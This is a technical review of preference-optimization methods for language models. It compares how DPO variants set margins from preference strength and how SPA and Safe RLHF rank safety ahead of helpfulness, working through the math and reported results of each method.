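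Reliability estimates can raise the margin a model learns from a divided vote, as the necklace pair shows. With all four votes in training, the best-fitting margin under DPO is about 1.1, which matches the three-to-one split. If RE-PO gives all four annotators a reliability of 0.9, it treats part of the dissent as error, and the best-fitting margin rises to about 1.5. At a reliability of 0.75, error alone accounts for one dissenting vote in four, so no finite margin fits best, just as with a unanimous vote.

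## The case for setting each margin by the strength of the preference

Estimating reliability helps to decide whether a label is right. An annotator can often also say how much better the preferred response is. Several groups of researchers argue that training should use this information by setting a larger margin for a stronger preference.

Meta did this with Llama 2 in 2023. Its annotators marked the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. In training its reward model, Meta subtracted a target margin that grew with the rating:

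$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - g(\text{rating})\big)$$

Meta found that the margin term could make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were easy to tell apart, according to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025). Meta later dropped the term because the improvement shrank as the amount of data grew, according to the Llama 3 report (2024).

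One possible reason is that a large dataset already contains information about how strong preferences are. Annotators nearly always choose a kind of response that is clearly better, but split when it is only slightly better. A reward model that sees many similar pairs will therefore learn a larger margin for the clear case without any strength ratings. If this is the reason, ratings should help most when data are scarce.

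### Hard labels and soft labels

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a request for an acrostic poem on the letters ABC. The preferred poem follows the pattern and rhymes, and it scores 10 out of 10. One alternative, "Apples fall, Birds fly, Cats sleep", scores 7. Another starts its lines with the wrong letters and scores 1. An ordinary (hard) label treats both comparisons as certain wins for the preferred poem. A soft label gives the probability that the preferred poem wins, which here is 0.7 against the poem that scored 7 and 0.95 against the one that scored 1.

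Strength can therefore enter the loss as a larger target margin with a hard label, as in Llama 2, or as a soft label. With a soft label $p$ and a reward margin $m$, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

With a soft label $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$, which is zero at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Training raises the margin if it is below this value and lowers it if it is above. For a label of 0.8, the value is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With a hard label and a target margin $g$, the slope is $-\sigma(g-m)$, which is never zero, so training keeps raising the margin.

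The table compares the two for the acrostic poems. The soft labels of 0.7 and 0.95 correspond to margins of 0.85 and 2.94, so the table uses those as the target margins. Each entry shows how strongly training pushes the margin wider, and a negative number means that training narrows it.

| Reward margin $m$ | Hard label, target 0.85 | Hard label, target 2.94 | Soft label 0.7 | Soft label 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
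| 0 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2.94 | 0.11 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.29 | −0.04 |

When a pair reaches its target margin, the push is still 0.50, the same as DPO's on a pair with zero margin. A target margin changes how hard training pushes on a pair, while a soft label also determines the margin at which the push ends.

With hard labels, the optimal margin is finite if the data contain votes on both sides. For the four necklace votes, it is 1.1. Setting a target margin of 1 on every vote raises it to about 1.8, which would match the votes if 86% of annotators had preferred the short answer, but only 75% did. Target margins can therefore make a model more confident than the votes justify.

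Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO) uses soft labels. If the preferred response scores $s$ points more than the rejected one, the label is

$$p = \sigma(a s)$$

where Kim and colleagues choose the constant $a$ by accuracy on validation data. The log-odds of $\sigma(as)$ are $as$, so the best margin is simply proportional to the gap in scores. The same labels work for DPO and for a separate reward model.

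### Scores from a judge model and votes from readers

Kim and colleagues took their score gaps from two datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated each response from 1 to 10. In SHP, which contains answers to Reddit posts, the score is positive votes minus negative votes. The researchers trained Google's open Gemma models and had GPT-4 grade them out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

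The 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.84 before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 7.53 with MMPO and 7.40 with DPO. After training on SHP, which uses Reddit votes, it scored 7.23 with MMPO and 6.49 with DPO, so MMPO improved the model while DPO made it worse.

Much of the gain on SHP may come from no longer treating near-ties as certain wins. When Kim and colleagues ran DPO on only the pairs with a gap of more than five votes, the score rose to 7.08, about 80% of the way to MMPO's. On UltraFeedback, however, removing the 6% of pairs with equal scores lowered DPO's score from 7.40 to 6.93. That drop is hard to explain by the loss of a few ties, and it is more than three times MMPO's gain of 0.13 on the same data, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

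The evidence that MMPO prevents overconfidence is better. Expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On test pairs from several human preference datasets, it was 0.198 for the DPO model and 0.097 for the MMPO model. During a third pass through the training data, DPO's margins rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, whereas MMPO's margins stayed moderate and its score rose. One would expect this if MMPO gives each pair a finite target margin and DPO does not. Lowering every label by the same amount, called conservative DPO, also gives a finite margin, but it scored only 7.12 on MT-Bench.

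Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser later got less favourable results for MMPO in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They tested it on HelpSteer3, where people had rated the strength of their preferences. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MMPO won 48.9% of comparisons with DPO on 400 prompts and 45.8% on another 800. They trained each method once and did not fully retune the older ones, so MMPO might do better with other settings.

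If a dataset has no scores, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating the gap between two responses from how similar they are. In UltraFeedback, less similar responses tended to have larger gaps in score, although with wide variation. Zhong and Mohri (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that guarantees for preference losses require a margin of separation between responses, and that this margin should adapt to how much the responses differ in meaning.

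But two answers can differ greatly in meaning even when the preference between them is weak. "Buy gold" and "buy silver" are opposite answers to the necklace question, though a reader may hardly care which one the model gives.

### Targets from the policy's own margins

Other methods need no scores, because they take the policy's current margin as the sign of strength. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, regard pairs with small margins as ambiguous and possibly mislabeled, and give them smaller targets. Pairs that the policy already separates well get larger ones. The loss for pair $i$ is $-\log\sigma(m_i - g_i)$, and before each training step the method chooses the targets by minimising

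$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log\sigma(m_i - g_i) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0), \qquad p_i = \frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}$$

Here $p_0$ gives every pair an equal share, so the second term penalises uneven targets, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign on this term, but its text describes a penalty.) Lowering a target reduces the first term most when the pair's margin is small, so the targets of those pairs fall furthest. Each pair's target therefore rises with its margin along an S-shaped curve.

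Applied to SimPO, the method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all four models tested:

| Model | SimPO | With dynamic targets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3 | 55.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 70.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 33.3 | 39.0 |

Sun and colleagues also flipped some of the training labels for the Mistral model. The method's gain over SimPO was 1.9 points with no labels flipped, 2.0 points with 10% flipped and 1.4 points with 20%. Its advantage did not grow as the labels got worse, as it should have if the method worked mainly by ignoring bad labels.

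They explain the benefit as a form of label smoothing, which replaces hard labels with soft ones. Their theorem gives the amount of smoothing $\varepsilon$ at which the two losses are equal. But for a pair with a positive margin, $\varepsilon$ has the same sign as the change in the target. When the method lowers the target of an ambiguous pair, the smoothing is therefore negative, which makes the label harder. Equal losses also don't imply equal slopes, and the slope of a loss with a target margin never reaches zero. The win rates are better evidence for the method than this theorem.

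AMaPO, the method of Deng and colleagues, follows nearly the opposite rule. It gives the largest targets to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and a target of zero to pairs above the batch average. For a batch whose margins have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, it computes

$$t = \max\left(\frac{\mu - m}{s}\,\mu,\ 0\right), \qquad g = \begin{cases}\beta e^{t} & \text{if } t > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } t = 0\end{cases}$$

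and uses $g$ in place of SimPO's fixed target. The exponential creates a jump at the average. Suppose $\mu = s = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, about the best value in the paper. A pair with a margin of 0.99 gets a target of 3.03 and a weight of 0.89, while a pair with a margin of 1.01 gets no target and a weight of 0.27. At a margin of −1 the target is 22 and the weight is almost exactly 1. AMaPO therefore divides each batch into pairs that need work and pairs that don't, and makes little distinction among those below the average. If the policy ranks a pair wrongly because the label is wrong, AMaPO pushes on it at full strength.

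AMaPO raised SimPO's length-controlled win rate from 44.7% to 46.1% on Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 32.1% to 34.5% on Mistral 7B Instruct, gains of 1.4 and 2.4 points. Dynamic targets gained 1.1 and 1.9 points on the same models. The two teams labelled their training pairs with different reward models, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the two rules give large targets to different pairs but produced similar gains, so the gains are weak evidence that either rule measures the strength of a preference.

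Deng and colleagues' ablations support the same conclusion. Starting from the Llama 3 base model, the full method reached a win rate of 26.3%, and removing the rescaling and the exponential together lowered it to 20.7%. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, the same change raised the win rate from 46.1% to 47.2%, and removing the zero target for pairs above the average raised it to 48.6%. On MT-Bench, however, the full method scored highest for the instruction-tuned model, with 7.2 compared with 6.7 to 7.0 for the reduced versions.

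### Making weak preferences count for more

A separate reward model can also supply the strength. Rho trains one first and uses its margin $h$ to weight the DPO loss for each pair. The method, MADPO, minimises $-w(h)\log\sigma(m)$, where

$$w(h) = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)} & \text{if } h > -\tau\\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } h \le -\tau\end{cases}$$

The coefficient $c$ depends on the size of $h$. It is greater than 1 for small margins, equals 1 at the threshold $\tau$, and falls below 1 for large margins.

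Suppose $c$ is 4 and the reward model gives a pair a margin of 1, which predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer the first response. A label for the first response gets a weight of 0.98/0.73 = 1.34, and a label for the second gets 0.018/0.27 = 0.07. If the labels split 73 to 27, the weighted total is the same as for a soft label of 0.98, and the best margin is 4 instead of 1. Rho proves that the best margin is $c\,h$ in general. This result requires the data to contain labels for both responses in the expected proportions. A pair with only one label still has no finite best margin, because the weight changes the size of the label's gradient but not its direction.

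MADPO enlarges weak preferences, contrary to the view that a weak preference should get a small margin. Rho argues that close pairs carry the most information and that ordinary DPO learns too little from them. MADPO is also meant to shrink strong preferences to prevent overconfidence.

The cap on the weight largely cancels this shrinking. Without it, a label that contradicts a strong preference would get an enormous weight and make training unstable. With it, such a label has a weight of 1, and repeating the calculation for $h \ge \tau$ gives a best margin of

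$$m^* = \log\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(-h)}$$

Since $\sigma(c\,h)$ is at least 1/2, the capped method's target margin is at most log 2 (about 0.69) below $h$. For $h = 8$ and $c = 0.5$, the target is 4 without the cap and 7.98 with it.

Rho tested MADPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A judge model compared each pair of summaries twice, with their positions swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) against DPO was 31% to 35%, depending on how randomly the models sampled their text. Nearly all of the gain came from enlarging weak preferences. A version that only enlarged weak preferences had a net win rate of 80% to 83% against the model before preference training, compared with 48% to 52% for a version that only shrank strong ones and 42% to 45% for DPO.

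This effect is large and opposite to MMPO's, and the tasks and sources of preference strength also differ. For a close pair, MADPO mostly follows the reward model and ignores labels that contradict it. That makes sense if the reward model has learned from many similar pairs and the individual labels are noisy, but if annotators truly disagree, it turns a small majority into near certainty.

### Asking which preference is stronger

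Chittepu and colleagues get information about strength by comparing preferences with each other. Given one pair in which A beat B and another in which C beat D, a labeller says which preference is stronger. The weaker preference then supplies the target for the stronger one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(m_{\text{strong}} - \operatorname{clip}_{[0,M]}\big(m_{\text{weak}}\big)\Big)$$

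The clip keeps the target between 0 and a maximum $M$, since unbounded targets made training unstable. The target is treated as a constant during training, because otherwise training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The target comes from a slowly updated copy of the policy so that it doesn't jump from step to step. Like other target margins, this one has no finite optimum.

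They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They first derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback's scores, then used GPT-4.1-mini to compare preferences from a sample of 5,000 pairs. The table gives the win rate against DPO according to UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Target margin | Wins over DPO, score-based | AlpacaEval 2, score-based | Wins over DPO, GPT-4.1-mini | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4.1-mini |
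|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | – | 11.7 | – | 7.7 |
| 1 for every pair | 54.9 | 11.7 | 53.1 | 8.4 |
| Gap in scores | 61.3 | 12.4 | 56.9 | 10.4 |
| Weaker preference | 62.4 | 14.2 | 62.2 | 11.1 |

The second and third rows test most directly whether strength matters, because they use the same loss and differ only in their targets. Replacing a fixed target with the gap in scores added 6.4 points with the full dataset and 3.8 points with the small one, according to UltraRM. That reward model learned from the same scores, however, so it may favour models trained to match them. On AlpacaEval 2 the gains were 0.7 and 2.0 points, with reported uncertainties of around 1 point on each result.

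The method that compares preferences trains the model only on the stronger of the two preferences in each comparison. When Chittepu and colleagues drew comparisons at random, as they did for the results in the table, a preference of middling strength was the stronger one about half the time, and the weakest preferences hardly ever were. The method therefore leaves out much of the data that a filter for near-ties would.

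Chittepu and colleagues also tried a version that trained on every preference equally often. It ranked 80.0% of test pairs correctly, compared with 71.1% for the random version, but won only 57.8% of comparisons with DPO. It did better on weak preferences and worse on strong ones, and they suspect that it overfitted to noise in the weak ones.

### Adjusting for uncertain prompts

Khorasani and colleagues' method, from September 2026, takes the strength from human ratings and adds a scale for each prompt. Some prompts are vague or hard to judge, and a rating of "much better" may mean less there. With a strength rating $k$ from the annotator and a learned scale $q(x)$, they replace the margin inside the sigmoid with one of two quantities:

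$$\frac{m - \tau k}{q(x)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{m}{q(x)} - \tau k$$

In the formula on the left, the pair reaches its target at $m = \tau k$ for any scale $q$, which only changes how sharply the push falls off around that point. If a pair is 2 short of its target, the push is 1.96 when $q$ is 1/2, 0.88 when $q$ is 1, and 0.37 when $q$ is 2. In the formula on the right, a larger $q$ also raises the target, which is $\tau k\,q(x)$.

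To learn the scale, Khorasani and colleagues divide the prompts into five parts and train five models, leaving a different part out of each. They compute each pair's margin with the model that was not trained on its prompt, then train a small network to predict $q$ from the prompt. The scale stays between 1/2 and 2 and has a geometric mean of 1. It tends to rise when margins fall short of the annotators' ratings, so the method pushes less for a large margin on prompts where the rest of the data does not support a strong preference.

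Their best version uses the formula on the left and divides each response's log-ratio by its length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, it won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO on 400 prompts and 65.3% on the other 800, according to a separate reward model. Its answers were slightly shorter than DPO's.

The ratings account for only a small part of this. On the 800 prompts, DPO with targets set by the ratings won 54.8%. Dividing by length as well raised this to 56.6%, below SimPO's 58.9% without ratings. Adding the learned scale raised it to 65.3%. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with targets set by the ratings won just 50.6%. These results suggest that knowing when to discount a rating may help more than the rating itself, though each method was trained only once.

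Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the scale has no clear meaning. It could reflect doubtful annotations, a difficult task, an unclear prompt or errors in the five models. Most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses. One comparison isn't enough to determine a prompt's scale, because doubling both the scale and the distance from the target leaves the formula unchanged. The network therefore has to estimate the scale from other prompts that look similar.

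### Whether strength ratings share a scale

The main objection to these methods is that one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that annotators who agree on the better response may still give inconsistent scores. Suppose two annotators rate equally strong preferences 1 and 3. Soft labels with $a = 1$ train the model towards a margin of 1 on the first annotator's pairs and 3 on the second's. If the ratings are instead used as target margins, the pushes at a margin of 2 are 0.27 and 0.73, and both continue beyond the target. The mismatch in scale gives soft labels the wrong stopping points and makes target margins emphasise the wrong pairs.

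Using a single judge for all the scores, as UltraFeedback does with GPT-4, removes differences between annotators, but the scores then reflect the strength of the judge's preferences, which may not match anyone else's. Reddit votes don't have a common scale, since a gap of five votes means less in a thread with thousands of readers than in one with twenty. Margins computed from the policy or a reward model share a scale, but they measure the model's confidence, which can be high even when people's preferences are weak.

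Chittepu and colleagues reply that comparisons between preferences need no numbers. An annotator who calls everything "much better" still has to say which of two preferences is stronger. This deals with people who use a rating scale differently, but not with people who disagree about which preference is stronger, and training would pool their answers. The experiments did not test whether the method works with several people, because one model or one set of scores supplied all the comparisons.

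The learned scale of Khorasani and colleagues could correct for ratings that are unreliable on certain kinds of prompt. But it depends only on the prompt, so two annotators who use the ratings differently on the same prompt get the same correction. A separate scale for each annotator would address the objection more directly, if the dataset records who gave each rating.

Even if everyone used the rating scale identically, how strongly people prefer a response would still differ from how many of them prefer it. If all four annotators slightly preferred the short necklace answer, their votes alone would push the margin up without limit, while their ratings would imply a small margin. The Bradley–Terry model defines the margin by the share of people who choose each response. MMPO converts the size of a score gap into such a share, which is correct only if people agree more often when the difference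 in quality is larger.

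## The case for ranking objectives, with safety before helpfulness

A target margin or a soft label can express the strength of a preference, but only as a single number. When one response is safer and the other more useful, that number can't show how anyone weighed safety against usefulness. Some researchers want to rank the two before training, with safety first, so that helpfulness decides only between responses that are equally safe, or safe enough.

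### The argument against fixed weights

The usual way to combine two objectives is to add their scores with fixed weights. Suppose a judge model scores responses from 1 to 10 on safety and on helpfulness, written as (safety, helpfulness). With equal weights, a thorough but dangerous answer scoring (4, 10) beats a cautious one scoring (9, 4), by 14 to 13. Doubling the weight on safety makes the cautious answer win by 22 to 18, but it still loses to an answer scoring (7, 10), by 24 to 22. Any fixed weights determine how many extra points of helpfulness make up for each lost point of safety.

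Huang and colleagues object to this trade in what they call high-stakes scenarios, where a bad answer could have severe consequences. They argue that even a slight loss of harmlessness in these cases can be ethically unacceptable. They add that fixed weights don't vary with who is asking or how risky the request is, so a model can end up too cautious or too permissive. There is also little annotated data on how people would make these trade-offs.

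They propose "priority alignment", in which the primary objective must reach a set threshold before training improves the secondary one. They write it as two minimisations:

$$\min_\theta G_a(\theta), \quad \text{then} \quad \min_\theta G_b(\theta) \ \text{ subject to } \ G_a(\theta) \le G_a^*$$

In this formula, $G_a$ and $G_b$ measure how far the model falls short on safety and on helpfulness. The paper calls $G_a^*$ the "optimal or acceptable threshold", which combines two different rules. If $G_a^*$ is the best safety the model can reach, the order is lexicographic, and no gain in helpfulness justifies any loss of safety. If it is an acceptable level, the model may be less safe in order to be more helpful, as long as it stays within the threshold.

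Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large neural network. SPA, short for Self-Priority Alignment, approximates the solution with preference pairs.

### How SPA makes its preference pairs

The model being trained generates all the data itself, without human labels. For each prompt it writes three or five responses. Random sampling gives enough variety on safety prompts, but the responses to honesty prompts came out too similar, so for those Huang and colleagues replace the system prompt half the time with one that tells the model to be open about its limits. The model then scores each response on each objective, using whole numbers from 1 to 10. Finally, it reads all the responses with their scores, writes one refined response intended to do better on both objectives, and scores that as well.

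The first of two filters keeps a prompt only if the refined response scores strictly higher than every sampled response on both objectives. Huang and colleagues take a failure as a sign that the model's judgement is unreliable on that prompt. But the maximum score is 10, so a prompt also fails if any sample already has a 10 for safety. This could be common. GPT-4o gave the original Llama model an average of 9.62 for harmlessness on one test set, and if those were whole-number scores, at least 62% of them must have been tens. If the model scores its own responses as highly, most prompts will fail the filter.

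The second filter looks at how widely the sampled scores $s_a$ and $s_b$ are scattered, using the determinant of their covariance matrix:

$$\det \Sigma = \operatorname{Var}(s_a)\operatorname{Var}(s_b) - \operatorname{Cov}(s_a, s_b)^2$$

A prompt passes if the determinant is above zero and below a limit, which the researchers chose from values between 10 and 50. The determinant is zero when one of the scores never varies, or when the two scores lie on a straight line. The researchers based the upper limit on a comparison of Mistral 7B's scores with GPT-4o's on 400 samples. They added samples in order of increasing scatter, and the match between the two models dropped sharply after about a third of the samples.

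SPA then forms pairs from the remaining responses. It prefers the safer response in each pair and uses helpfulness to break ties. The absolute differences on the two objectives must add up to at least a threshold of 2 to 4 points. Only some of these pairs encode Pareto dominance, contrary to what Huang and colleagues say. For example, a response that scores 9 for safety and 4 for helpfulness ranks above one that scores 6 and 7 in lexicographic order, but does not dominate it because it is less helpful.

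Training uses the SimPO loss and multiplies each pair's loss by a weight

$$w = \left(\frac{\Delta}{\bar\Delta}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \Delta = \big|\,G_a(y) + G_b(y) - G_a(y^-) - G_b(y^-)\,\big|$$

where $y$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one, $G_a$ and $G_b$ are now their scores, $\bar\Delta$ is the average of $\Delta$ over the batch, and $\alpha$ is between 1 and 4.

### Which pairs the model learns from

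The rule for selecting pairs adds up the absolute differences, while the weight compares the summed scores. The two can give very different results.

| Preferred | Rejected | Gap for selection | Gap for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 8) | (6, 5) | 6 | 6 |
| (9, 4) | (6, 7) | 6 | 0 |
| (9, 2) | (8, 8) | 7 | 5 |

The pair in the middle row is a typical case for a priority rule, since the safer answer is less useful. It passes selection easily, but both responses total 13, so its weight is zero and the model learns nothing from it. The pair in the bottom row gives up six points of helpfulness for one point of safety and gets almost as much weight as the top one. When the objectives conflict, the weight is smallest if the gain in one equals the loss in the other and grows as the difference between them increases, which nothing in the idea of priority calls for.

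The first filter limits the effect of conflicting pairs. For example, a prompt might have three samples scoring (9, 4), (6, 7) and (6, 5), and a refined response scoring (10, 8). The refined response beats the samples by 5, 5 and 7 points in total score, while the samples differ from each other by 0, 2 and 2. With $\alpha = 2$, the three pairs that include the refined response get 93% of the weight.

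A similar imbalance arises on every prompt that passes. The refined response scores higher than both members of a conflicting pair on both objectives, so its lead in total score over the lower-scoring member is always larger than the gap between the two members. For every conflicting pair, the same prompt therefore also has a pair that carries more weight and on which the objectives agree.

SPA therefore learns mostly from pairs in which one response is both safer and more helpful. Any weighted sum of safety and helpfulness with positive weights would rank the responses in those pairs the same way.

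### What SPA achieved

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct on 300 prompts each from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuard, two safety datasets, and 400 from HoneSet, which tests honesty. They tested on 500 prompts from each dataset. The table shows the Llama model's safety and helpfulness scores, as judged by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Supervised fine-tuning here means training only on SPA's preferred responses.

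| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o | PKU-SafeRLHF, Claude | WildGuard, GPT-4o | WildGuard, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62, 5.23 | 8.52, 5.74 | 8.22, 6.09 | 6.80, 5.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.68, 5.57 | 8.67, 5.90 | 9.79, 3.20 | 7.46, 6.42 |
| SPA with DPO loss | 9.96, 5.80 | 8.53, 5.69 | 8.35, 5.93 | 7.00, 6.03 |
| SPA with unweighted SimPO | 9.87, 6.98 | 9.41, 7.08 | 8.92, 5.45 | 8.17, 6.24 |
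| SPA | 9.90, 7.14 | 9.48, 7.13 | 8.85, 6.22 | 8.22, 6.40 |

SPA beats the original model on both objectives in every column. On HoneSet it raised honesty from 6.30 to 7.75 and left helpfulness almost unchanged. The results for Mistral are less even. Claude's scores on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from (7.95, 7.16) to (9.42, 8.37), but on WildGuard they rose only from (4.94, 5.05) to (5.19, 5.22).

The judges used the same scoring prompt as the model did when it scored itself, so SPA trained the model on the criteria used to test it. As a check, two doctoral students and two undergraduates compared pairs of responses. They agreed with GPT-4o on 76% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model, dataset and objective. This supports GPT-4o's scores on each objective, but the students did not say how much helpfulness they would give up for safety.

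Self-Criticism, an earlier method in which a model evaluates and improves its own answers, was more helpful than SPA on PKU-SafeRLHF but less safe. It scored 9.65 for safety and 7.68 for helpfulness, against SPA's 9.90 and 7.14. Huang and colleagues suggest that it was more helpful because it answered some harmful requests. They also averaged the two scores with safety counting 5, 10 or 20 times as much as helpfulness, and SPA came first each time. SPA beats Self-Criticism on this average whenever safety counts more than about 2.2 times as much as helpfulness.

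The comparison with Reward Soups shows that little of the gain comes from ranking. The original method combines models trained on different rewards. Huang and colleagues instead scored candidate responses with a weighted sum and built preference pairs from the totals. With weights of 9 to 1 in favour of safety, the model scored 9.90 for safety and 6.17 for helpfulness, making it as safe as SPA but 0.97 points less helpful.

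If safety and helpfulness are each scored from 1 to 10, weighting them 9 to 1 ranks responses as SPA's rule does, except that it ties pairs where the safer response is one point ahead on safety and nine behind on helpfulness, such as (10, 1) and (9, 10). SPA's lead in helpfulness must therefore come mostly from something other than the rule, probably its refined responses and filters. When Huang and colleagues removed the filters, both scores fell by more than 0.1.

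Some of the lead may also be due to chance. Raising the weight on safety from 7:3 to 8:2 lowered the safety score from 9.80 to 9.30, and raising the weight again to 9:1 increased the score to 9.90. More weight on safety should not lower the safety score, so differences of half a point may be training noise.

The researchers also tested the Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF on two other datasets. On JailbreakTrigger, SPA raised safety from 9.07 to 9.80 and helpfulness from 4.99 to 6.35. On WildGuard, it raised safety from 8.22 to 9.29 but lowered helpfulness from 6.11 to 5.26. The version with the DPO loss did better than SPA on both objectives on both datasets. General ability changed little. MT-Bench scores rose in three of four cases, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than about two percentage points.

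### Priority as a large weight

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that their method captures the lexicographic order. It starts by combining the objectives into one utility,

$$u(y) = \lambda\, G_a(y) + G_b(y)$$

They show that $u$ ranks responses lexicographically if $\lambda$ is larger than $2M$ divided by the smallest possible difference in safety, where $M$ is the largest absolute helpfulness score. On a whole-number scale from 1 to 10, this means a weight above 20, but any weight above 9 is enough because helpfulness scores differ by at most 9. Putting safety first on this scale is therefore equivalent to giving it a large fixed weight. With a weight of 10, for example, a response with safety 7 and helpfulness 1 gets 71, while one with safety 6 and helpfulness 10 gets 70.

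A finer safety scale requires a larger weight. If safety scores can differ by as little as 0.01, the weight must exceed 900, and on a continuous scale no finite weight is enough. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no other formula works either. At each level of safety, a utility function would have to give a higher number to helpfulness 10 than to helpfulness 1. The intervals between these pairs of numbers could not overlap, and each would contain a rational number. A continuous scale has more levels of safety than there are rational numbers, so no such function exists. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each response a single real-valued reward, so it can represent a strict priority only if safety comes in steps.

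If a policy maximises this utility with a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, its odds of giving response $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{(u(y_1) - u(y_2))/\tau}$.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the response with higher utility is also more probable, assuming the reference model has little bias. The conclusion can fail without that assumption. For example, if the reference model makes an unsafe response 1,000 times as likely as a safe one, and the exponent is 5, the trained policy still makes the unsafe response nearly seven times as likely.

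The last theorem applies to a different loss from the one Huang and colleagues trained. It assumes a squared loss that trains the gap between the two log-ratios towards $(u(y) - u(y^-))/\tau$. With a safety weight of 10, the target is $27/\tau$ for (9, 4) over (6, 7), where the objectives conflict, and $33/\tau$ for (9, 8) over (6, 5), where they agree, so the conflicting pair counts nearly as much as the other. The loss they trained has no reference model and no $\lambda$, and it gives the conflicting pair a weight of zero. Their theorem therefore supports a different method that would enforce the priority more directly.

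### A strict order or a threshold

The choice between a strict order and a safety threshold changes which model counts as best. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4o scored the DPO version of SPA 9.96 for safety and 5.80 for helpfulness, and the full method 9.90 and 7.14. Under a strict order, the DPO version ranks first because it is 0.06 points safer, although it is 1.34 points less helpful. With a threshold of 9.9, both are safe enough, so the full method ranks first because it is more helpful. It also ranks first under a weighted sum unless safety counts more than about 22 times as much as helpfulness.

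Under a strict order, small measurement errors can also decide the outcome. Claude reversed the order of those two versions on safety, giving the DPO version 8.53 and the full method 9.48. On WildGuard, GPT-4o's scores would put supervised fine-tuning first because it scored 9.79 for safety, even though it scored only 3.20 for helpfulness. Claude gave the same model 6.42 for helpfulness. The two judges' helpfulness scores for the other Llama models on WildGuard never differ by more than 0.8, so either the 3.20 or the 6.42 may be a mistake.

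Thresholds are common in research on robot control. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) describes methods that optimise one objective while the others meet set levels, sometimes with some slack. SPA could add a threshold by capping safety scores before comparing them. With a cap of 9, responses scoring (10, 4) and (9, 8) for safety and helpfulness would tie on safety, and the second would win because it is more helpful.

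Someone still has to choose the threshold, which can be hard. The same paper points out that engineers often can't tell in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. It is no easier to know what a safety score of 9 from a judge model means.

### Limits on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) bases its threshold on crowdworkers' judgments. Crowdworkers mark a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then say which of two responses is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. For example, a full answer to someone asking how to become a serial killer would be more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful.

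Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately increased their agreement. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement in the overall labels therefore probably came from annotators weighing the two objectives differently, though most of it remained when they judged one objective at a time.

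Dai and colleagues train a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness labels and a cost model $C$ on the harm labels, with a cost of zero marking the line between safe and unsafe. Ideally every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limit the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

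The constant $d$ controls how strict the limit is. Training maximises $R - \lambda C$ and adjusts $\lambda$ throughout, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The objective is still a weighted sum, but the safety limit determines the weight.

After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model called Alpaca fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to crowdworkers. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. From the second round on, researchers added prompts they had written to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement came from better data as well as the constraint.

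Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest weights each favoured one objective at the expense of the other, and the intermediate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable weight. This supports the complaint that good fixed weights are hard to find, although seven widely spaced values could easily miss a good one.

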